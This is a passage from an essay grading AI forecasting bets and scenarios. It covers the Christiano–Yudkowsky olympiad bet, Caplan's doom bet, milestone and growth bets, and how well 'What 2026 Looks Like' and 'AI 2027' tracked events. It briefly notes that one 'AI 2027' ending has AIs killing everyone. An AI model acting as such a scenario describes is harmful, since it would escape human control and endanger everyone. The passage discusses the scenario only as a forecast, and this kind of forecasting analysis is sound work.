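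How the companies reached gold also weakens his reason for expecting a harder takeoff. In 2022 he imagined somebody making a serious effort in a neglected field, but in 2025 two of the richest AI companies reached the same score within days of each other, using the kind of model the whole industry was spending its money on. OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the olympiad. Contestants have 90 minutes per problem on average, well within METR's time horizon for GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month. Most of the tasks behind that estimate involve software, but the olympiad result doesn't look far ahead of the trend in METR's time horizons.

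Noam Brown, a researcher on OpenAI's project, said that the result surprised many people at the company and that it came from a small team pursuing an idea few believed in. That is closer to the sort of progress Yudkowsky expects. Overall, though, the medal seems to justify only a small part of the planned shift in belief towards a hard takeoff.

The case for earlier dates is stronger. A commenter who appears to be Christiano, writing under the 2023 post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, estimated that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times longer than olympiad problems. He expected that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equally large improvements in algorithms, could take AI from an olympiad gold to research able to transform the economy, though developers would also need to build suitable training data.

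Another commenter there doubted that the medal would mean much, because skills that seem to require general intelligence in people have often turned out to be possible without the rest of it. AlphaGo Zero is a precedent. After the 2025 contest, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard made a similar point, recalling that he had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and could not help anyone there with research. But AI systems had proved new mathematical results by 2026, so in this case the contest skill turned out to be a step towards research.

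### How much the 2025 problems revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medal was weak evidence of new abilities, because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. It used ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 5 is an easy olympiad problem and 50 is a "brutal" one.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What the AI systems did |
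| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by laborious calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the straightforward route people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the straightforward route people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the straightforward route people take |
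| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and one rated at least 50, a level only two earlier problems in that period had reached. The results therefore showed that AI could solve medium problems but not an extremely hard one, and did not show whether it could solve problems of intermediate difficulty.

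AI could already solve medium problems. In May 2025 Google had reported that a version of its Gemini model solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. The evaluation group MathArena gave the new IMO problems to models that were already public, and the best one solved problem 3 in one of four tries. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because the experimental models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Reliability matters for other work that a computer cannot check automatically.

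Epoch AI is probably right about the difficulty, but its argument is less complete on problem 1. That problem was the easiest for people, yet none of the public models MathArena tested solved it. Experimental models did, apparently by thinking longer to make up for poor spatial intuition.

Before the contest, the analyst Greg Burnham warned in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that a medal might grab headlines without revealing much. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly by grinding through a favorable set of problems. But he gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6 or produce a creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3, though it was exceptionally easy for a problem 3. The medal therefore surprised him less than the kind of system that won it.

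Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because Epoch AI was asking what the medal added to what people knew in July 2025, while the bet compared forecasts from 2021, before the systems that made the medal unsurprising existed. Christiano wrote shortly before the contest that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Most of his error was already visible by then. If the contest problems had been harder, AI could have missed gold, and the result of the bet would not have shown that error.

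## Other public bets, and why so few were agreed

After hours of discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to bet on the olympiad and almost nothing else. Yudkowsky had found it easier to agree on a bet with Caplan, in January 2017, about whether the world would end. Caplan had never lost a public bet at the time.

### The Caplan bet

Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of their bet, because Yudkowsky could not collect winnings if the world ended. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Only AI outside human control counts, so Caplan would also win if somebody deliberately used an obedient AI to end the world.

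Suppose Yudkowsky can borrow or invest at a real interest rate $r$ (the rate after inflation) and puts the probability of doom by 2030 at $p$. He breaks even when the $100 equals the present value of what he expects to repay:

$$100 = \frac{(1-p) \times 200}{(1+r)^{13}}, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
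| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Taking the same $100 therefore implies very different beliefs depending on the borrower's other options. Anyone paying off a credit card should take Caplan's money, whatever they think about AI. Caplan's acceptance is equally weak evidence of what he believed. He considered the idea of doom by 2030 fanciful, but if he could safely earn 2%, the terms would have suited him at any probability below 35%. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. One reader thought the outcome depended most on whether both men would remember to settle up.

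Yudkowsky also warned people not to read much into the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one on AlphaGo and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his. He proposed this one half as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak for humanity's benefit. Although his instinct had been that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for, he said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. It is therefore weaker evidence of his timelines than its wording suggests.

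A commenter on Caplan's post described an older bet with much longer odds. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth taking for Yudkowsky only if he thinks that outcome has less than a 1% chance. Interest can't explain these odds, since turning $10 into $1,000 over twenty years takes a real return of about 26% a year. But the bet is about whether such an AI would be fatal, so it isn't a forecast of when anyone will build one.

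Caplan later announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn had accepted the same terms, with $250 paid at once against $500 in 2030. These terms are worse for the pessimist the later the bet is made. With six years left, repaying double means paying about 12% a year, and the break-even probability at a 5% interest rate is 33% instead of 6%.

The same reasoning applies to the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, because people have little reason to save for a future in which they will be either rich or dead. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote. They estimated that if the market was wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. The low rates are better evidence of what investors believe than a $100 bet is, though many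 investors may never have considered the question.

### Seven tests for short timelines

Bets on milestones that come before any catastrophe avoid the problem of collecting winnings after one. In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by listing seven events and offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and wanted three to one in their favor for 1 January 2030.

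Two people accepted. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, staked $500 against $500 on the earlier deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger, who works on AI safety, staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one. He said he was betting on frightening progress towards FOOM by then, not on FOOM itself.

Barnett later went through the list and found fault with nearly every item.

| Event | Barnett's later comment | Position in October 2026 |
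| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend already pointed above 90% within a few years | Average score met in 2023; unclear for every subject |
| One training run of over 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Certain to happen if training compute kept doubling every six months | No publicly known run that large; the cost is unclear because companies seldom publish it |
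| Over 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs can pass its tests | Unclear; developers now mostly report other tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that unloads a dishwasher reliably at about human speed | Still probably right to doubt it | Not shown to the standard required |
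| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime | Not shown to the standard required |

The two mathematics results are enough to decide both bets against Barnett and Besiroglu. A strict judge might still question the MATH result, because the terms excluded results from models that had seen the test problems in training. In 2024, one commenter cited evidence that models had seen them. Another was unconvinced because the evidence relied on versions of the problems with changed numbers, which can be harder.

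Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded before the deadline, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. After a Google model called Minerva did unexpectedly well on MATH in mid-2022, Barnett had put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points. When Barnett finally read through the MATH problems himself, he found that many were simple exercises. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2.

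Two readers made worse predictions. One, who worked with robots, expected AI to fail all four of the academic tests even by 2030. The other expected all seven events to happen by 2024.

Readers complained that the offer did not contradict the post it answered. Helm-Burger's side of the bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two of the events would happen by 2030, while the post gave its dangerous scenario little more than a 30% chance. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give them much more. He is right that they should be more likely than AGI, but a person could easily believe the post and still be only 60% confident in the events, which is too low to take the bet.

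The winners therefore deserve only modest credit for the result. When Barnett took the 2030 bet, he said he had a more than 50% chance of losing but thought the odds made it worthwhile. That puts his probability of losing between 50% and 75%. Even if Helm-Burger had been completely certain, he would have outscored Barnett by less than one bit.

Losing also changed Barnett's mind less than his opponents thought it should. He said his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant doing very well on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. In *Updating my AI timelines* he explained that the 2047 date allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. Without those, he would lean towards betting on transformative AI before 2039. He saw a huge gap between passing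 tests and changing the economy, and his list contained almost nothing about the economy.

Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted his bet. One commenter suspected that people with short timelines did not quite believe what they said. Barnett thought most had simply not looked closely at the tests, which seems likelier, since he had not looked closely at them himself. The terms were also unattractive. Someone who set aside $1,500 until 2030 to win $500 would earn under 4% a year, paid at a time when they thought money might be useless. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a series of two-year contracts to reduce this problem.

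### Bets on growth and on AGI

The largest of these bets, agreed in August 2026, is about economic growth (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person will rise at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against it. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count.

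At four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning. But if they win, they will be living in a much richer country, where an extra dollar matters less. If a dollar is then worth half as much to them, they need about a 33% chance to break even. Moll's side has an advantage because it collects when money is still scarce, so each dollar it wins is worth more.

This bet does not separate pessimists from gradualists, although it appears to divide people who expect dramatic AI from people who don't. Explosive growth that shows up in official statistics is much closer to what Christiano expects than to what Yudkowsky expects. A follower of Yudkowsky could take Moll's side, expecting ordinary growth until AI causes human extinction.

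Two smaller examples have similar limits. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that AI's effects on the world, good or bad, are dramatic enough by the end of 2044. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, to be settled by a question on Metaculus. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure. The offer is a clear statement of confidence, but it came from one person who wanted the bet to be interesting and could not afford a large stake.

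### What Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to bet on

Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events would surprise people with views like Christiano's. In September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's outlook had been more wrong than right about 2015 to 2020, and offered to bet on 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims were about a later stage, after AI had risen out of "the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence had subsided. A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried again.

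They had no shortage of candidates.

| Possible test | What each man thought | Why it did not become a bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World output doubles in four years before the end | Christiano expected it; Yudkowsky thought it almost ruled out | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
| Trillions of dollars invested in AI | Christiano expected it; Yudkowsky thought it nearly ruled out | Yudkowsky wanted something that would happen sooner |
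| Nvidia's profit margin on chips shrinks | Christiano expected it | Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast |
| Income from Codex grows smoothly | Christiano expected it; almost nothing would have surprised Yudkowsky much | They had no measure of smoothness |
| Software progress worth as much as doubling the hardware | Yudkowsky guessed three months of it; Christiano about a year | They never wrote terms |
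| Language models need a new design to get much further | Yudkowsky thought this would favor his view | He would not say which changes would count |

Yudkowsky suggested a bet on Codex in which Christiano would take his own predicted path and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else but that". Christiano instead wanted a single figure, with one man betting above it and the other below. He doubted that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if the product failed to make money. Yudkowsky would have won his version of the bet, because income from AI programming tools rose far above Christiano's path. But he would have deserved only a little credit, because "anything else" covers most of what could happen.

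The disagreement about software was more promising, because Yudkowsky's and Christiano's numerical guesses differed by a factor of four. In the Epoch data used to revise Cotra's biological anchors, algorithms became three times as efficient each year. At that rate, software progress takes about seven and a half months to give the same benefit as doubling the hardware. This falls between the two guesses, slightly nearer to Christiano's. But Christiano also predicted that the computing power needed for a given task would usually fall by less than half each year, which was too slow. Yudkowsky expected software to matter more and more as AGI approached, so he could reasonably say that his view hasn't been properly tested yet.

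Secrecy prevented a bet on new architectures. Yudkowsky said that if GPT-style models stopped improving without a change in architecture, this would support his view that human brains differ from those of our ape-like ancestors in kind as well as size. Christiano objected that developers had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky would not count those, though he would have counted the transformer. He declined to explain where he drew the line, for the same reason that he kept his own ideas about AGI private. That reason may be sincere, but the two could not settle a bet without agreeing on which changes counted.

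The growth test was also ambiguous. A week after agreeing that a year of 10% growth would count in Christiano's favor, Yudkowsky described growth of about 10% from a fourfold increase in the production of computing power, and said this would feel more like part of a FOOM story. Christiano might have counted the same growth as support for his own view, because he expected computing hardware, software and research to reach 10% to 20% of the economy before AI took over its own improvement. To distinguish the two views, a bet on growth would also have to specify which industries grew.

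### Little to predict, or little to disagree about

Christiano thought the search failed because Yudkowsky's view predicted so little before the end. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep even very capable AI from earning much, and Christiano realized that this ruled out most of the obvious tests. He accepted that, but he objected to Yudkowsky's habit of counting past events as support for his own view. Yudkowsky had said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, refuted Hanson's way of thinking.

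Some evidence also suggests that the two men expected similar things. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if, ten years later, AI was a big deal but there was still no AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. He could imagine self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions, none of which would have contradicted Christiano's views. Cotra said it wasn't obvious that Yudkowsky expected the technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did.

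A forecaster who thinks almost anything could happen is still making a forecast, which can be scored if they state how widely their probabilities are spread. Suppose Christiano had given a 70% chance that Codex's income would fall in a middle range, and Yudkowsky had given 40%. A result inside the range would have favored Christiano by 0.8 bits, and a result outside it would have favored Yudkowsky by one bit. They could have done this for dozens of products and tests without agreeing on what general intelligence is. Each question would have revealed little about whose view was better because they agreed about the near term, but that doesn't explain why Yudkowsky put numbers on so few of them.

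## Two scenarios that can be graded: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

Kokotajlo made dated predictions about the years before takeoff, a period Yudkowsky would say little about. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of how AI would develop from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a story in which takeoff happens in 2027. By late 2026 readers could check almost all of the first story and about half of the second.

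### Write a story, wait and compare

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then wrote each year through 2026 as a continuation of the one before. He distrusted most stories about the future because their writers choose the ending first. Writing year by year also forced him to decide questions that a general discussion can leave open, such as whether chips would be scarce in 2024. He said he had made up many details, and he expected events to depart from the story quickly.

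Kokotajlo later used this approach to forecast dates. He and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describe the remaining steps in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. After a while, they check whether events are roughly following the story. If so, they estimate the *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. They then stretch or compress the rest of the story's timeline to match.

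Even a good forecaster should expect a multiplier somewhat below 1, because the scenario follows the most likely path. An event can be delayed by decades but can't happen before today, so its most likely year is usually earlier than its median year.

Stories also invite generous grading. If a story makes 35 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

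$$0.8^{35} \approx 0.0004.$$

A few misses are excusable in a scenario, so readers judge whether it was mostly right. Their verdict depends on which sentences they count as predictions, how far they let a date slip, and whether they accept a loosely similar event as a match. They seldom mark a scenario down for important events it left out.

Graders disagree, for example, about chip exports. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 China and the United States would be in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, counted this as a miss in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) because he took the prediction to mean mid-2024. The journalist Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), gave him credit for predicting the battle. A literal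 reader could call the sentence correct, since the battle was under way in 2024, while a strict one could give it no credit because the United States had already restricted exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC by the end of 2020.

Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held the story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one that they had written in 2021. Asking for a comparison is reasonable, but hardly anyone else wrote such a story, so there is no direct rival to compare his with.

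### What 2026 Looks Like, year by year

The table gives the main checkable claims from the original text.

| Year | Kokotajlo's story | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right; ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2022 | Four leading companies have huge models trained on images as well as text | About a year too early |
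| 2023 | Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, revenue soon covers it, and hype is intense | Broadly right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars are not coming soon | Wrong; Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Close to outside estimates |
| 2024 | The hype fades and the chip shortage eases | Wrong |
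| 2024 | AI propaganda is widespread and effective | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models run longer | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Three years late; Meta's Cicero did roughly this in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Right, though probably too low |
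| 2026 | Stocks boom and chips are scarce, but world growth has not sped up | Right, except that the earlier shortage had never ended |
| 2026 | The internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

Kokotajlo's most impressive prediction was the order of events. In his story, programs that predict text become chatbots. Developers then have the models write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and later combine several models that call on one another. He called these combinations, now known as agent frameworks, "bureaucracies". He expected the notes to work poorly in 2024 and longer running times to become the main interest in 2025. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so he was off by only a few months. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with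 the exact years.

Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build agents. He thought they would train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, and that people would soon play video games with AI friends. Companies instead trained their models on mathematics, programming and web research. He now thinks he should have considered the cost and revenue, since processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little money. He also pointed out that Cicero, a Diplomacy AI, played as well as people only when they did not know they were playing against an AI.

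Kokotajlo's biggest error was about propaganda, which takes up much of his account of 2024 and 2026. He described campaigns using AI to change people's opinions in the months before "Harris' election", which Kamala Harris lost. He predicted that by 2026 most people would live inside one of four online territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but that the propaganda might be as powerful as he had said without anyone noticing. That may be true, but this forecast can't be counted as correct if nobody can detect the effect.

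Kokotajlo and Collier also agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories. When she suggested that people with short timelines tend to expect too much progress in the physical world, he replied that he had also predicted no self-driving cars, but that prediction underestimated progress.

Such a list leaves out developments the story didn't cover. In programming and mathematics, AI progressed faster than in the story. Kokotajlo hardly mentioned programming, although OpenAI released Codex the month he published the story and programming became the first big business for AI agents. Nothing in his account of 2025 suggested that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

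In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded the 35 predictions he found for the first three years and judged 19 completely right. His yearly figures give nine more that were partly right or ambiguous and seven that were wrong, although his row of totals lists eight and six. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell as he predicted further ahead, with seven of nine predictions completely right for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. This is a good result for a story, but it falls well short of Alexander's claim that Kokotajlo "got it all right", which Alexander immediately qualified.

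### How much people already expected in 2021

Thane (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have considered "What 2026 Looks Like" a slightly boring default forecast. If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for being well informed but little credit for having better judgment than his peers.

Some of what the scenario predicted was already happening or being discussed when it was published. The day after publishing, Kokotajlo added a note that chatbots in China already had ten million active users and brought in $420 million a year. Some GPT-3 users had noticed in 2020 that the model did better on a problem when it wrote out the steps. Branwen had argued publicly that scaling would continue, and Kokotajlo took his trends for model size partly from Cotra's work on biological anchors.

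But other well-informed people expected less, so Kokotajlo's scenario was not simply common knowledge. The skeptical LessWrong post about larger language models, Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling and Christiano's forecast for Codex were all less accurate than his picture of 2026.

The scenario's underlying numbers were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected better methods to cut the compute needed to train a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. That is a factor of $10^{1/5} \approx 1.6$ a year, which is closer than Cotra's 1.3 to the 3.0 in Epoch's later data but still far too low. He also expected companies to spend a little less than Cotra expected. His dates came out about right because he underestimated both how much effective compute AI needed and how much it got, and the two errors offset each other.

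What 2026 Looks Like ends before the period about which Kokotajlo disagreed most with other people. In a later review of the story, he wrote that his median date for powerful AI had been about 2029. His unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over, with a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He complained that many readers who thought powerful AI was more than twenty years away had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. If he is right about those readers, the story's accuracy up to 2026 is only weak evidence for his timelines over theirs.

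### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Its AIs take over programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the AIs kill everyone and another in which people slow AI development in time to prevent that. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote a full draft period by period, discarded it and started again. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

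In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the individual measures varied widely.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Rapid growth, shown on a graph | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
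| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research | Higher than their later estimates | Behind schedule |
| Computing power | Several figures | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run |

The time horizon has two results because the graph published with AI 2027 contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical model run that reached automated programming on the scenario's schedule, but a third slower than the line on the graph. The lower figure seems the fairer grade because the graph is what readers saw. The research speed-up was behind the forecast mainly because AI 2027's authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. A single multiplier for speed can't properly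 represent that error in the starting point.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, where the story did well. When Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. When they averaged within each category first, the result was between 58% and 66%. They preferred the second method, even though it gave a lower score, because they thought the main uncertainty was what AI could do with a given amount of computing power.

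To turn a multiplier into a date, start with the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027, when takeoff begins in the story. At 65% of the pace this takes

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months},$$

which leads to December 2027. The 33 months to superintelligence become about 51, or until mid-2029.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
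| 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the projected start of takeoff by eleven months. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the supply of computing power and researchers to grow more slowly after 2025. When they allowed for this, the projected takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

It is hard to say whether 65% is a good result without a rival forecast to compare it with. If someone had published the same story at half the speed, real progress would have been 1.3 times as fast as in that story. Kokotajlo's story was about 1.5 times as fast as real progress, so the rival would have been closer. If real progress had instead been 75% as fast as in Kokotajlo's story, his would have been closer. Few people published anything comparable, but *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone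 underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months had been too slow, so Kokotajlo's overestimate was the less common mistake.

### Authors as their own graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their calculations in a spreadsheet, but they had to estimate some of the results themselves because no company publishes the size of its largest training run or a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up its research.

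Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. AI agents could order food or book a trip but struggled to win many users, while programming agents spread quickly. The two conceded that the race was closer than in the story, where OpenBrain led its competitors by three to nine months. They estimated the real lead between American companies at no more than two months. A commenter on their post replied that no company was clearly in the lead, since each was ahead in something different, and that Lifland and Kokotajlo had not said which company they meant. The commenter also asked how often a company must update its models for "frequently updated" to come true.

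In an August 2026 update for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead raised the multiplier to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and type of average used. Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast.

Part of this change came from grading a different set of predictions. The August assessment dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which included the biggest numerical miss, and the late-2025 computing figures, which had mostly been on schedule. The revision therefore doesn't cleanly measure any speedup in AI progress between February and August, though revenue and programming ability did rise quickly.

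The August update also graded the story's account of 2026. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", fitted events well, but the next, "China Wakes Up", mostly did not. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or given priority to acquiring computing power in the way the story described. In the story, OpenBrain protects its systems against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and the update expressed doubt that real companies had reached that standard.

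AI 2027's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey the authors had chosen in advance showed no increase, but they suspected it was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that they had this impression because they talk to people who already follow AI. Kokotajlo agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey over his impressions. Another criticism was that public attention doesn't measure how fast AI improves, so it should not have affected the multiplier. The authors partly accepted this, and leaving out public attention would have raised their score.

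### The story's figures for 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo listed several figures from the story in advance as tests for 2026.

| Measure | Story's figure for 2026 | Latest reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | OpenAI near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources; unconfirmed |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | OpenAI seeking about $1.4 trillion; not completed |
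| Speed-up of AI research | 1.9 times | No agreed measurement |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | Beyond what METR can measure reliably |

The revenue prediction has probably come true early. Axios reported the figure for OpenAI on 29 September 2026, weeks after other reports had put the company's revenue at just over $40 billion, which is a reason for some caution. But Reuters had separately reported, citing one source, that Anthropic passed $65 billion at the end of July. If either report is correct, a leading company was already above $55 billion. Anthropic's IPO prospectus leaked in early October, according to *AI #188* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and may provide firmer numbers.

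OpenAI's valuation is well below the figure in the story. Bloomberg reported in late September that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Even if investors agree, that is 56% of the story's figure. Valuation is a doubtful measure of AI progress, though, because it mostly reflects what investors expect to happen later.

The research speed-up is the most important of these figures, because takeoff in the story depends on it, and it is also the hardest to check. METR (2026) estimated that AI made researchers at Anthropic about 2.8 times as productive. It assumed that they produced eight times as much code, spent half their time coding and got no help from AI with anything else, which gives $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. The story's figure of 1.9 is for progress in AI software as a whole, which also needs computing power for experiments.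 If labor and computing power counted equally and only labor improved, METR's estimate would imply a gain of $2.8^{0.5} \approx 1.7$. Modest changes to these assumptions could put the result above or below 1.9.

### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their median dates several times since publishing *AI 2027*. Their main milestone in 2026 was the *automated coder*, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

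| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Median later than 2027 | 2030, for a slightly more demanding milestone |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Kokotajlo's figures for December and April come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's come from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), on the news site AI Productivity. This is a weaker source, but the AI Futures Project confirms that his date moved by a similar amount.

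The move to later dates attracted the most attention. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would arrive this decade. He repeated his view that the story was "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that the team had moved its forecast for automated programming to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed the Guardian's article in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

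Marcus was roughly right about what Kokotajlo believed at the time, but "postponed" suggests that the authors had confidently expected AGI in 2027. They are partly to blame for that impression, because they put the year in the title and their explanation about medians was easier to find after people had complained. Alexander's announcement, however, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Marcus also made a clear forecast that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

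Within five months of Marcus's post, Kokotajlo had moved his median about a year and a half earlier. A forecaster can reasonably reverse direction like this. If his revisions always went the same way, he should have made them sooner, as Yudkowsky had complained about Metaculus. But dates that move by more than a year every few months are weak guidance for anyone making plans, and people who quote only the latest one will overestimate its precision.

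By August the project was also estimating the date from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$\log_2 19 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

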